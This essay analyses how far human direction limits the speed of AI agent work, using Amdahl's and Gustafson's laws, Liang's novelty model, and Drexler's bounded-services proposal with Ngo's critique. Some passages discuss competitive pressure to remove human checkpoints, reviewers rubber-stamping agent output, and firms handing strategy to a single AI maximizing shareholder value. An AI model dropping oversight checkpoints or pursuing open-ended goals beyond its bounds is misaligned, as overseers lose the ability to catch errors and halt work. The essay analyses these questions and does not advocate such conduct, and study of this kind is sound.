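# How far human direction limits the speed of AI work

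## The basic argument: why faster machines still wait for people

Human direction is the goals, reviews, corrections and choices of what to do next that people contribute to AI work. How far it limits the speed of that work is an open question, and most of the argument about it relies on Amdahl's law, an old rule from computer engineering. The law applies to a job in which one part can speed up and another cannot. Speeding up the first part helps less and less, because the second still takes as long as before. In AI work, the argument goes, the person is the part that cannot speed up, so the job cannot take less time than the person needs, however fast the machines become.

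Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps between one human input and the next, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes the common "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which a person reviews and steers an agent's actions throughout the run. People stay in the loop partly because the results are better. The paper cites studies of three systems (Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI) in which agents steered by a person outperformed agents working alone, although those systems ran on weaker models than today's and the gain may have shrunk since. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) sorts the person's effort into four kinds: saying what the result should be, checking the output, correcting errors, and breaking the job into pieces that an agent can handle.

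### The delegation loop

Suppose a small firm wants to move its invoicing software to a new database. The project takes 40 hours of work, 4 of which are human direction. The project lead sets a task, such as copying the customer records, and an agent does it. The lead then reads the result, asks for any needed corrections, and picks the next task. This cycle is the delegation loop, and each point where the agent stops for the lead to review its work is a checkpoint.

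If the project takes sixteen passes through the loop, and each pass takes the lead 15 minutes and the agent 2 hours and 15 minutes, the total is 4 hours of human time and 36 hours of machine time. The agent does nothing during the lead's 15 minutes, because its next task depends on what the lead finds. For example, if the lead finds duplicate customers in the copied records, the agent has to merge them next, and if it had already gone ahead with the invoices, it would have to do them again.

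If the firm replaces the agent with one that works ten times as fast, the machine time falls from 36 hours to 3.6. The lead still needs 4 hours, so the project takes 7.6 hours instead of 40. The tenfold faster agent therefore speeds up the project by a factor of only 5.3.

### The formula

To get the general rule, set the original length of the job at 1. Call the share of that time that nothing can speed up the serial fraction, s. Here it is the part that waits on a person, 4 hours out of 40, so s = 0.1. The rest of the job, 1 − s, is machine time. If the machine part runs N times faster than before, it takes (1 − s)/N, and the whole job takes

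new time = s + (1 − s)/N

The speedup is the old time divided by the new time, and the old time was 1:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. With s = 0.1, the limit is 10. The figures for the invoicing project are as follows.

| Machine speedup (N) | Machine time | Human time | Total | Overall speedup | Human part of the total |
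|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 h | 4 h | 40 h | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18 h | 4 h | 22 h | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 3.6 h | 4 h | 7.6 h | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 22 min | 4 h | 4.4 h | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2 min | 4 h | 4.0 h | 9.9 | 99% |
| no limit | 0 | 4 h | 4 h | 10 | 100% |

The human part took a tenth of the project's time when the machines were slow. With machines a hundred times faster, it takes nearly all of the time, although the lead does exactly the same work. The two parts are equal at N = 9, where each takes 4 hours. Beyond that point, halving the lead's time saves more than doubling the machines' speed. At N = 100, doubling the speed again would save 11 minutes, while halving the lead's time would save 2 hours.

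When machines are very fast, small amounts of human time also have a large effect on the overall speedup. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, plotted the formula for a computer with 1,024 processors. The speedup is 1,024 with no serial part, 91 with a serial part of 1%, and 48 with 2%. In a 40-hour project, 1% is 24 minutes, about the length of a short meeting.

### What Amdahl argued in 1967

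In the spring of 1967, IBM asked Gene Amdahl, one of its computer designers, to speak at a conference on the merits of a single very fast processor. The rival design was the ILLIAC IV, Daniel Slotnick's proposed machine in which one control unit would drive many arithmetic units at once. Amdahl (1967) based his argument on measurements showing that "data management housekeeping" had made up about 40% of the instructions computers executed, a 
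share that had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve that share, but very probably could not reduce it to a third of its size. Since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, it alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. The formula gives about the same range, since half of 40% is s = 0.2, with a limit of 5, and a third of 40% is s = 0.13, with a limit of 7.5. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

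The published law is other people's version of Amdahl's argument. His paper has no equations, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 remarked, and accounts of where the formula came from differ a little. Amdahl (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, recalled working out a formula for the talk, but the talk's figures were not published and he did not keep them. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), Willis Ware put the algebra into a report for the RAND Corporation three years after the talk and called it "Amdahl's law". *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983), an article in the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, credits the model to Ware and does not mention Amdahl. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, says Amdahl's successors constructed it.

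Amdahl wrote in 2007 that he had meant his law as an upper limit for one type of computer under the operating systems of the time. Végh, however, holds that it covers any activity that can run partly in parallel, even outside computing, as long as the shares are shares of time. Végh is right about the algebra, since the derivation only adds two durations, but Amdahl's caution does apply to the value used for the serial fraction, s. By 1988 Gustafson was reporting serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8% for three engineering and physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories, far below the 13% to 20% that Amdahl had thought the best attainable. Amdahl's estimate of s turned out to be wrong even though the formula held, and anyone who estimates the human share of AI work runs the same risk.

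### One project sooner, or more projects a day

Discussions of AI often confuse limits on latency with limits on throughput. Latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish, and throughput is the amount of work finished per day. Amdahl's law, as applied to the invoicing project, gives a limit on latency. The project cannot finish in less than the 4 hours its sixteen human steps take end to end.

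The lead's time limits throughput. Suppose the lead can spend 6 hours a day on directing and reviewing (the lead's attention budget), and each task needs 15 minutes of that time. Then the lead can direct at most 24 tasks a day, regardless of how many agents are running or how fast they run.

Engineers who study queues have long known about this second limit. Denning (2008), in *Queueing Networks*, gives the example of an airline with 1,000 ticket clerks who share one reservation computer. Each clerk pauses for an average of 60 seconds between transactions, so together they can submit at most 1,000/60, or about 16.7, transactions per second. The system already handles 16 per second, with a wait of 2.5 seconds for each. An infinitely fast computer would remove the wait but raise throughput by only about 4%.

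*Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on the same methods, explains that the sum of a job's steps sets the minimum time to finish it, while the single slowest step sets the maximum rate at which jobs can be completed. A change can therefore improve one limit and worsen the other. In the chapter's example, an insurance company choosing new computers for twenty sites expected one model to perform 1.5 to 2 times better than the old machines. A transaction took 4.6 seconds of processor time and 4.0 seconds of disk time on the old machines, and an estimated 5.1 and 1.9 seconds on the new model. The total fell from 8.6 to 7.0 seconds, so a lone user could hope for a somewhat quicker answer. But the slowest step took longer, which lowered the maximum at a busy site from about 780 transactions an hour to about 710. Benchmark tests confirmed that the new model did worse with roughly fifteen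 or more terminals in use, and found the gain at lighter loads negligible.

In teams that use AI, the slow step is often review. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, gives the example of a team that can draft 4 pieces of work a day, review 5 and integrate 9, so its output is 4 a day. If AI agents double the drafting to 8, output rises only to 5, because the team can't review more than that, and unreviewed drafts pile up at 3 a day. If the team also raises its review capacity to 8, output rises to 8. Wang leaves rework and uneven quality out of this calculation, and both could make the real gain smaller.

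The two limits have different remedies. Hiring a second lead would let the firm direct 48 tasks a day, but the invoicing project would still need its 4 hours as long as each decision depends on the one before. Cutting each human step from 15 minutes to 10 would ease both limits, raising one lead's cap to 36 tasks a day and reducing the project's minimum time to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Delay slows the project without adding to the lead's workload. Suppose each of the sixteen results sits in the lead's inbox for an hour before the lead opens it. The cap is still 24 tasks a day, but the project now takes 56 hours, 20 of them spent waiting on a person, and agents a hundred times faster would speed it up by only 2.8 times. The formula therefore has to include all the time the work waits for people, not just the minutes they spend on review. That includes nights and weekends if the agents stand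 idle then.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation is arithmetic, so any dispute has to be about its assumptions. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, identifies one as a fixed split between serial and parallel work. The law needs four assumptions when applied to the delegation loop.

- The amount of work is fixed. The firm wants its invoicing software moved and nothing else, however cheap machine time becomes. Gustafson's law, the best-known reply to Amdahl, drops this assumption and lets the job grow with the machine.
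- The human share is fixed. The project needs sixteen checkpoints whether the agent is mediocre or excellent. A better agent might need four. A faster one might also produce so much more material that the lead has to stop it more often.
- Human time and machine time do not overlap. The 1983 Los Alamos article calls the equivalent assumption in computing a "two-state machine": at any instant either all the processors are running or only one is. In the loop, either the lead is working or the agent is. With perfect overlap the project would take 4 hours at N = 10 instead of 7.6, though it still could not take less than 4.
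- Human steps do not themselves get faster. The lead takes 15 minutes per task before and after the change of machine. If software helped the lead to decide in 5 minutes, the limit for this project would rise from 10 times to 30.

The formula also leaves out coordination, so it overstates the speedup. Végh notes that it ignores the time spent splitting up the work, passing messages and waiting for the last part to finish. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a correction for teams of agents, multiplying N by an efficiency E below 1, on the grounds that agents coordinate in natural language, which is less exact than the protocols computers normally use. With E = 0.8, ten agents on the invoicing project would give a speedup of 4.7 instead of 5.3. The limit is still 10, because enough agents can make up for any constant loss. But if the overhead grows with every processor added,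 the speedup peaks and then declines, as *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* showed for parallel computers.

In computing, the law sets an upper limit that real systems usually fall short of. That limit is less secure with people in the loop, because the firm may be able to reduce the human hours by having fewer or quicker checkpoints. Only some ways of doing this keep the lead in charge.

### Four views of the limit

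Opinion divides roughly four ways. The first view is that the limit is firm, because work with anything new in it needs human judgment in proportion to its size, and better agents reduce the human hours per task without eliminating them. Liang gives the most explicit model of this view. The second is that people can raise the limit and remain in charge by handing over larger tasks, reviewing more selectively or organizing themselves differently. The third is that the wait is a welcome protection, because every checkpoint is a chance to catch a mistake or call a halt before the machine goes further. The fourth is that the wait gives competitors a reason to remove people, and that this reason gets stronger as machines improve. At N = 1, a rival that skipped human direction would finish the invoicing project in 36 hours instead of 40. At N = 100, it would finish in 22 minutes instead of 4 hours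 and 22 minutes.

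## The view that human direction sets a firm limit

On this view, the human direction a project needs grows in proportion to its size, so large and small projects have the same serial fraction s and the same limit on speedup. Liang says programmers who work with agents commonly find that the agents make them faster, but that a task twice as long still takes about twice as much of their own time to explain, check and correct. Liang started from this experience and built a mathematical model to explain why it might happen.

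### The novel fraction and the four costs

Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. An agent can guess many of them because it has learned how people usually want such things done. The novel fraction, ν (nu), is the share of decisions that it can't guess reliably. In the invoicing project, an agent would know that a date column should hold dates, but it wouldn't know whether the firm wants to keep customers who have bought nothing for ten years.

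The lead has to answer questions like that. If explaining one decision counts as one unit of effort, explaining takes an average of ν units per decision. Three other kinds of effort also grow with the length of the task.

- Checking costs c_v per decision, because the person has to look at some minimum share of the output.
- Correcting costs c_c per decision. Small errors add up as the agent works, so the person has to step in at regular intervals.
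- Breaking the job into pieces costs c_d per decision. Liang gives no separate argument for this cost.

The total human effort, H, is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

Suppose the invoicing project involves 400 decisions, and the lead takes 4 minutes to explain one. If ν is 0.05, the lead has to explain 20 decisions, which takes 80 minutes. If c_v is also 0.05, checking takes another 80 minutes. With c_c at 0.03 and c_d at 0.02, correcting takes 48 minutes and breaking up the job takes 32, which brings the total to the lead's 4 hours. A project with 800 decisions would take 80 hours in all, 8 of them the lead's, so the limit would still be a tenfold speedup. Gustafson's reply to Amdahl depended on the serial part staying small while the job grew, but if Liang is right, the time spent on human direction grows in proportion to the job.

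Liang also concludes that human effort must either grow in proportion to the task or, if all four costs are zero, stay constant however large the task is. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. It follows directly from Liang's choice to write each cost as a constant times E, because each cost must then either grow in proportion to E or be zero.

### The five assumptions

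The model assumes that decisions are independent, so each needs its own explanation. In real tasks, decisions often form a hierarchy, and one instruction from the lead, such as "when two records disagree, keep the newer one", can settle hundreds of them. Liang accepts that this could reduce the explaining by a large factor, but still expects the total to grow almost as fast as the task, for instance 8 times when the task grows 10 times. Liang doesn't derive this claim, and the number of decisions one instruction settles surely varies a lot between jobs.

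In the model, every decision is also either novel or routine, but in practice an agent might guess a decision correctly 70% of the time. Liang argues that this changes little, because if every decision has some chance of needing a person, the expected number that do still grows with the length of the task. That is true as long as the chance does not fall as tasks get longer.

Another assumption is that a person has to inspect the output to know whether it is right. There are exceptions, since a computer can run software tests and check mathematical proofs. Liang says machine checking could make the effort of verification constant, and expects AI to take over such work quickly, but strategy, design and writing more slowly.

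Liang also assumes that people know what they want before the work starts, but often they don't. The lead might see a draft of the new invoice and only then realize that customers relied on the old layout. When people work out what they want partway through, the limit is firmer, because they have to stay available to react. Liang's model leaves out agents that pursue their own goals, which would need no instructions.

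The last assumption is that the agent does not learn during the task, and Liang thinks this is the most likely to fail. Suppose the chance that a decision needs explaining falls as the agent gains experience, so that the first decision certainly needs it, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The person would then explain about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000, and only about 8.2 in a task of 2,000. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no system learned this way, because agents add to their working text during a task but do not update the model itself. But an agent that keeps the lead's answer about inactive customers in its notes does not have to ask again, so some of this effect may not need a new kind of learning.

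### What the simulations add

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, running each size 50 times in each of four settings. The program randomly determined whether each decision was novel, whether the agent got it right, and whether the agent caught its own mistake. It added up the person's effort: 1 unit for each novel decision, a small amount for checking every decision, and 2 units for each mistake the agent missed. An exponent of 1 in the results means doubling the task's size doubles the human effort.

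| Setting | Novel fraction | Agent's success on novel decisions | Own mistakes caught | Exponent | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 0.1 | 30% | none | 0.999 | 0.377 |
| Medium novelty | 0.3 | 30% | none | 1.004 | 0.841 |
| High novelty | 0.8 | 30% | none | 1.002 | 1.990 |
| Medium novelty, better agent | 0.3 | 70% | 80% | 1.004 | 0.360 |

The exponents were almost bound to come out as they did, because every decision in a setting is assigned the same odds and the same amounts of effort, so the total has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. The last column is also simple arithmetic. In the low-novelty setting, explaining takes 0.1 per decision, checking 0.05 and correcting 0.23, for a total of 0.38. Liang acknowledges this, calling the formula "bookkeeping" and describing the simulations as runs of the model that do not prove it.

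The human effort per decision matters more for the speed of the work than the exponent does, and it varies a great deal. In another experiment, Liang changed only the share of decisions for which the agent could infer what the person wanted, and left out the effort of correcting mistakes. The person spent 1.05 units of effort per decision when the agent could infer none, 0.151 when it could infer 90%, and 0.060 when it could infer 99%. Human effort was still proportional to the size of the task, but it had fallen by a factor of 17.5. The same reduction would cut the lead's 4 hours to less than 14 minutes and raise the limit on the invoicing project from 10 to 175.

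Checking accounts for 0.05 of the 0.060 units of human effort left at 99%. An agent that could infer 99.9% would bring the total down only to 0.051, so beyond this point the limit depends on how much effort checking takes. Checking also takes most of the effort in a calculation that Liang uses to argue that even 1% novelty makes human effort proportional to the task in the long run. At 2,000 decisions, the novel ones take 20 units and checking takes 100, so at these values checking is the larger obstacle, even though the model is named for novelty. The formula would give proportional growth even with no novelty, because Liang included a fixed amount of checking for each decision.

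Liang's most important concession is that ν shrinks as agents learn from more past work and as people turn new problems into routine ones. The pace of AI work would then depend on how fast ν falls and for which tasks, and the formula does not specify either.

### Sharing the decisions among several people

So far one person has made all the decisions. Liang also modeled a team of n people, each with agents, in which everyone's work has to fit with everyone else's. The time to finish is

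T = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

where c is the human effort per decision, β the cost of coordinating with each colleague, τ the factor by which agents multiply a person's output, and γ the cost of integrating that output. The first term falls as the team grows and the second rises, so some team size is best. For a task of 5,000 decisions, Liang's figures give a best size of 100 people without AI and 18 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten.

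When human effort per decision falls tenfold, the time to finish falls only from 100 units to 55, because people with faster agents produce more for their colleagues to absorb. But the time to finish grows more slowly than the size of the task. If each task has the best team size, one four times as large takes twice as long and about four times as much total human effort.

This result assumes that decisions are independent, since otherwise different people could not make them at the same time. But Liang argues that in scientific discovery each insight depends on the one before, so extra thinkers don't help. A single task can't fit both descriptions. If decisions are independent, the firm can hire more reviewers, and the limit is on throughput per person. If they form a chain, the limit is on latency and depends on the chain's length, as with the sixteen steps of the invoicing project. The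 model has no variable for chain length, so it is better evidence for a limit on how much work one person can direct than for a minimum time for any one piece of work.

### Judgment as the slow step in programming

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, describes the limit from a software developer's side. A developer can start another agent with one sentence, but finishing its work requires a person who can tell whether the code is right and fits with what the other agents changed. Osmani compares the developer to a lock in the programming language Python that lets only one thread of a program run at a time. He argues that judgment is the serial fraction in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that can't be done in parallel, and that running eight agents just lengthens the queue of work waiting to be judged.

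By this account, a developer can run twenty agents and feel fully occupied while finishing very little. Switching between agents also slows the developer, who has to spend minutes recalling what each one was doing and never recalls it perfectly. Osmani advises developers to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most is a low single-digit number.

These are one developer's observations, without measurements, and Osmani's own advice would loosen the limit. He would have agents write tests or produce screenshots to prove the "boring 80%" of the work, and keep human attention for the remaining 20%. If those are shares of review time, the same developer could handle five times as much work. Osmani also wants developers to review several agents' work in one sitting, and to keep hard problems, such as a strange bug or the design of a system, away from parallel agents. Those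 hard problems fit the firm view best, because the work on them consists of judgment.

Osmani also points out that developers can exceed the limit by reviewing badly. A tired reviewer may accept an agent's code because forming an opinion about it takes too much effort. The developer then finishes more work but loses track of how the system operates, and discovers this when something breaks. So the limit is firm only for people who insist on reviewing the code properly.

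Liang's own evidence also comes largely from software. In a randomized trial by the research organization METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on code they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Liang argues that the tasks were novel to the AI, so explaining and checking took more time than the agents saved, much as in the high-novelty simulation, where the person would do better to work alone. However, the trial used tools from early 2025, and METR's 2026 follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. More importantly, the trial compared the same kind of task with and without AI. Neither the trial nor the surveys and benchmark scores that Liang cites alongside it measure whether human effort doubles when the size of the task doubles.

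### A discovery without human input

Liang also argues that agents are likely to speed up the routine parts of science but leave discovery about as slow as before, because nearly everything at the frontier of knowledge is novel. Liang applies this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If insight makes up 10% of scientific work and everything else becomes instant, research speeds up only tenfold, and the century of progress takes ten years. Finishing in five years would require insight to be only 5% of the work. For the near term, Liang expected AI to be very good at exploiting what people already know and "mediocre at pushing the frontier".

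In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central conjectures of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and hundreds of later papers built on it, according to *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

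Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, which the exponential time hypothesis ruled out. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) to do so. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to present the result more clearly, and the paper came out on October 27. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result.

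It is hard to think of a more novel decision than one that specialists had missed for 27 years. Liang puts this kind of work, a "novel algorithm with test suite", among the tasks where machine checking lowers human effort but leaves it proportional to the size of the task. In this case, however, no human effort went into finding the algorithm. Elsewhere Liang is more careful, and allows that agents might explore on their own in mathematics and that human effort is constant when the goal is fully specified and a machine can check the answer. The refutation is consistent with those passages, but it contradicts the broader claim that AI is held back wherever the work is new.

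The broader claim already had a weak point. Liang argues that insights have to come one after another, but notes that the effort behind them may be the AI system's own. If it is, the insights come at the machine's speed. Liang gives the example of a system that thinks 100 times faster than a researcher and gets through a year of insights in a few days. Discovery may well be serial, but human speed limits it only if people have to supply some of the insights.

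People still take part in some of this work. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have solved a famous problem with the help of the company's AI (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The 3-SAT result refutes the general rule that work at the frontier always needs human input, but it doesn't show how often that input is unnecessary.

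### Checking a proof without reading it

The 3-SAT result also bears on the assumption that checking grows with output. Anthropic has a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. People then need to check only that the statement at the top expresses what they meant to prove. Szeider made that check for OpenAI's result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim correctly, though with a somewhat weaker bound than the one in the paper.

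Machines can check far more than anyone could read. Udinmwen reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (September 2026) that Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, with limited human guidance. Reading all 13 million lines at one per second, without stopping, would take a person five months. If people had needed to spend a fixed amount of time reviewing each line, the project would have been pointless.

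People take longer to understand a result than to learn that it is true. According to a label on its page, humans understand "some parts" of Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, and on November 5 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported on a race among mathematicians to simplify AI proofs. Human understanding will still limit the speed of research if people have to understand one result before they choose the next problem, but not if they only need to know that the result is true.

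### Finding a solution and choosing the problem

Nearly all the human direction behind the 3-SAT result came before the machine started. Impagliazzo and Paturi had decided the question was worth asking and had stated it precisely enough that a person or a machine could check an answer. Anthropic does not say who gave its model the question. Even if a researcher did, choosing a well-known open problem takes minutes, and one choice can be used for thousands of attempts.

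This suggests that having humans choose the problems may not slow research much while there are precisely stated questions left to work on, and mathematics has many. Once those are gone, someone still has to decide which new questions matter. A proof checker can't help with that, because it can't tell an important theorem from a trivial one.

A precise question can also get a correct answer that isn't useful for what someone had in mind. Szeider worked out how large a puzzle has to be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every combination. Even with the better of the two versions in the paper, the puzzle needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Theorists now know whether a faster method exists in principle, which is what they had asked, but an airline that wanted faster scheduling software would have to make a different request.

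Liang's best argument for a firm limit is that people may discover some of their preferences only when an agent proposes something that violates them. Suppose someone gives an agent $10,000 and asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal takes one sentence to state and one look at the accounts to check, but the person may not want an app that is legally questionable, collapses after six months, or serves a market they can't support. Liang expects the number of such discoveries to grow with the complexity of the work, so human effort would grow too. That is plausible for much of what businesses and governments do, where nobody can write down in advance everything that would make a result unacceptable. But Liang offers no measurements of how often people make these discoveries, and a few general rules, given early, might settle many of these cases before they arise.

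## The view that the limit can be raised with people still in charge

If a few general rules can settle many decisions, the same hours of human direction can cover a much larger job. On this view, people with faster machines will take on these larger jobs, and the total speedup will rise without anyone giving up control. The mathematics comes from Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl.

### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

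At Sandia, Gustafson ran three simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors: stress in a beam, waves on a surface, and unstable fluid flow. They ran 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times faster than they would have on one processor. The serial parts took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson explained that hardly anyone uses a bigger computer to run the same problem in less time. Engineers instead choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time constant and let the problem grow. Loading the program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, so nearly all the extra work is in the part that many processors can share.

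To derive his formula, set the time the enlarged job takes on the fast machine at 1, and call the serial share of that time s'. The remaining 1 − s' is machine time, and a machine N times slower would need (1 − s')N for the same work. The serial part takes s' on either machine. The speedup is the time on the slow machine divided by the time on the fast one:

speedup = s' + (1 − s')N

Suppose the firm with the invoicing software gets agents that are 100 times faster, but still gives the project 40 hours, 4 of which are the lead's. In the 36 machine hours, the agents move the records, compare every invoice the firm has ever sent with its bank statements, and test the new database against all of them. The old agent would have needed 3,600 hours for this, so the whole project would have taken 3,604 hours with the lead's 4. The speedup is 3,604/40, or about 90. Amdahl's formula gave 9.2 for the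 same N and the same 10% human share.

### Why both formulas are right

The two formulas use different definitions of the human share. In Amdahl's, it is a share of the time the job would take with the old agent. In Gustafson's, it is a share of the time with the new one. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that a short equation turns one into the other:

s = s' / (s' + (1 − s')N)

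For the enlarged project, s is 4/3,604, or about 0.001. With that value and N = 100, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 90. Lu makes the same point by rewriting Gustafson's law in Amdahl's form, with a parallel share that rises as the machine grows.

According to Shi, Gustafson confused the two shares. The 0.4% to 0.8% at Sandia were shares of the time on the parallel machine, and Amdahl's s for the same programs was only 0.0004% to 0.0008%. Shi's reading fits the results, since Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016 with those values. The Sandia results were therefore consistent with Amdahl's law and showed that s can be tiny when the problem is very large.

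Gustafson's law does not help a firm that only wants its original project done sooner, because that project still takes 4 hours and 22 minutes. The law applies when the firm has more work worth doing and the lead can direct that work without spending much more time.

### When human direction grows more slowly than the work

At Sandia, the serial part hardly grew with the problem, but human direction might grow with it. The table below shows the speedup when the machine work in the invoicing project grows a hundredfold and the agents are 100 times faster.

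| Growth in human direction | Lead's time | Machine time | Total | Total with the old agent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 h | 36 h | 40 h | 3,604 h | 90 |
| Tenfold | 40 h | 36 h | 76 h | 3,640 h | 48 |
| A hundredfold | 400 h | 36 h | 436 h | 4,000 h | 9.2 |

The amount of human direction can grow a good deal without bringing back the old limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the work. If it grows in proportion to the work, as in Liang's model, a large job is sped up no more than a small one.

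Human time stays small when one instruction covers many cases. Suppose 1,000 of the firm's files write dates in an old format. The lead spends 15 minutes writing an instruction to convert them and another 15 checking the results of an automatic test. Ten thousand files would take the same half hour. A few files won't fit the rule, though, and if 1% of the files need a 4-minute decision each, the lead spends another 40 minutes per thousand files. This extra time grows in proportion to the number of files, but at a hundredth of the rate it would if every file needed a decision.

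Now suppose the firm promises each of its 1,000 business customers an invoice designed to suit that customer. The lead has to decide on each design separately, because a choice made for a hospital is a poor guide to what a builder will want. At 4 minutes each, the choices take 67 hours, or about 11 days of the lead's attention budget. Faster agents would produce the drafts sooner, but the lead would still need about 11 days to make the choices.

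Liang accepts Gustafson's law only for routine work. But one of Liang's own examples of constant human effort is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its instruction was always the same, yet it produced shapes that biologists did not know. How much direction a job needs seems to depend less on how new its results are than on whether one statement of the goal covers the whole job.

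### Drexler's bounded services

A person can direct a larger job only if the AI systems doing it keep to what the person asked for. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed dividing the work among AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources in a limited time. One of his examples is a translation service, which might need to know a great deal about the world but only translates. The agent that copies the firm's customer records would also count as a service, because it stops once it has copied them. Drexler contrasted these services with a general agent that can do any task, improves itself and pursues open-ended goals.

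Many researchers expected competition to produce general agents because nothing else would be as useful. Drexler replied that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single job calls for every ability. People need a way to get new services, and developing a service is itself a task that other services can perform. Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, while people decided what to ask for. Developers could also test each part separately and have one system criticize another's proposals.

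Drexler thought someone would probably build a general agent unless others prevented it, since advanced services would make it easier to build. He claimed that people who declined to build one would give up little of value.

### The human role in automated research

Drexler expected the people in AI research to move from doing the technical work to describing tasks and judging results. He distinguished three ways they could be involved. Participation means carrying out a step of the research, so everything after that step has to wait for a person. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing the results. Monitoring means watching things such as where computing power goes and what new components can do, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

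On this account, people have to slow AI research down only if they take part in it, not if they just direct it. AI systems could run experiments without pause to find better algorithms, while a researcher read the results every Friday and adjusted the objective for the following week. Drexler thought that progress per hour of human effort could rise this way with no obvious bound.

This works as long as the research can usefully continue while it waits for guidance. If the researcher finds on Friday that the objective was wrong, the week's experiments are wasted, and with machines 100 times faster, that is what used to be about two years of work. The 3-SAT result avoided this problem because researchers had stated the question precisely in 1999 and a machine could check the answer. A laboratory that is still working out what it wants from a new model has to check results more often, and some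 of those checks will delay the next experiment.

Drexler treated products separately from basic research, because products affect people directly and their development needs a lot of human guidance. He did not count this guidance as a delay, since finding out what people want is part of making a product for them. An architect who never consulted the client would finish the plans sooner, but the client might not want the house. That is a good reason to spend the time, but the invoicing project still needs the lead's 4 hours.

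He did suggest ways to reduce those hours. An AI system could learn from news, law and fiction to predict what people approve of, and ask a person only when a matter seemed likely to concern them and it could not predict their view. A service with many users could also learn from all of their corrections at once. If 1,000 firms used the same service to move their databases, one lead's 4-minute explanation of how to handle duplicate customers would work out to about a quarter of a second per firm. This depends on the firms wanting the same thing, just as the instruction about dates depends on the files being alike.

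### Where critics expected a loss of speed

Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) as a reply to Drexler after several months of conversations with him. Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before any single system could do all of it. But he doubted that a collection of services would stay competitive if people had to understand how it fitted together. In Drexler's plan, each service has a known job. Ngo argued that people aren't clever enough to choose the best way to divide up a complex task, and that a system that learns its own internal organization would do better. By 2019, systems that learned a whole task at once were already beating systems assembled from parts that people had designed.

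Ngo also thought many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. To write the reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service for understanding an idea and another for writing an essay would share that work.

Events since then have partly borne out Ngo's view. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, pointed out that Drexler's report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task in the economy, but one model now does many of those tasks. A firm can still give a general model a bounded task, as the lead does with the customer records, so this counts against Drexler's picture of the technology more than against his advice on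 how to use it. However, the firm now chooses whether to impose those bounds, and it can drop them if they slow the work.

Ngo expected firms to do that. In his example, a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. The firm then has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up with a single system whose goal is to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

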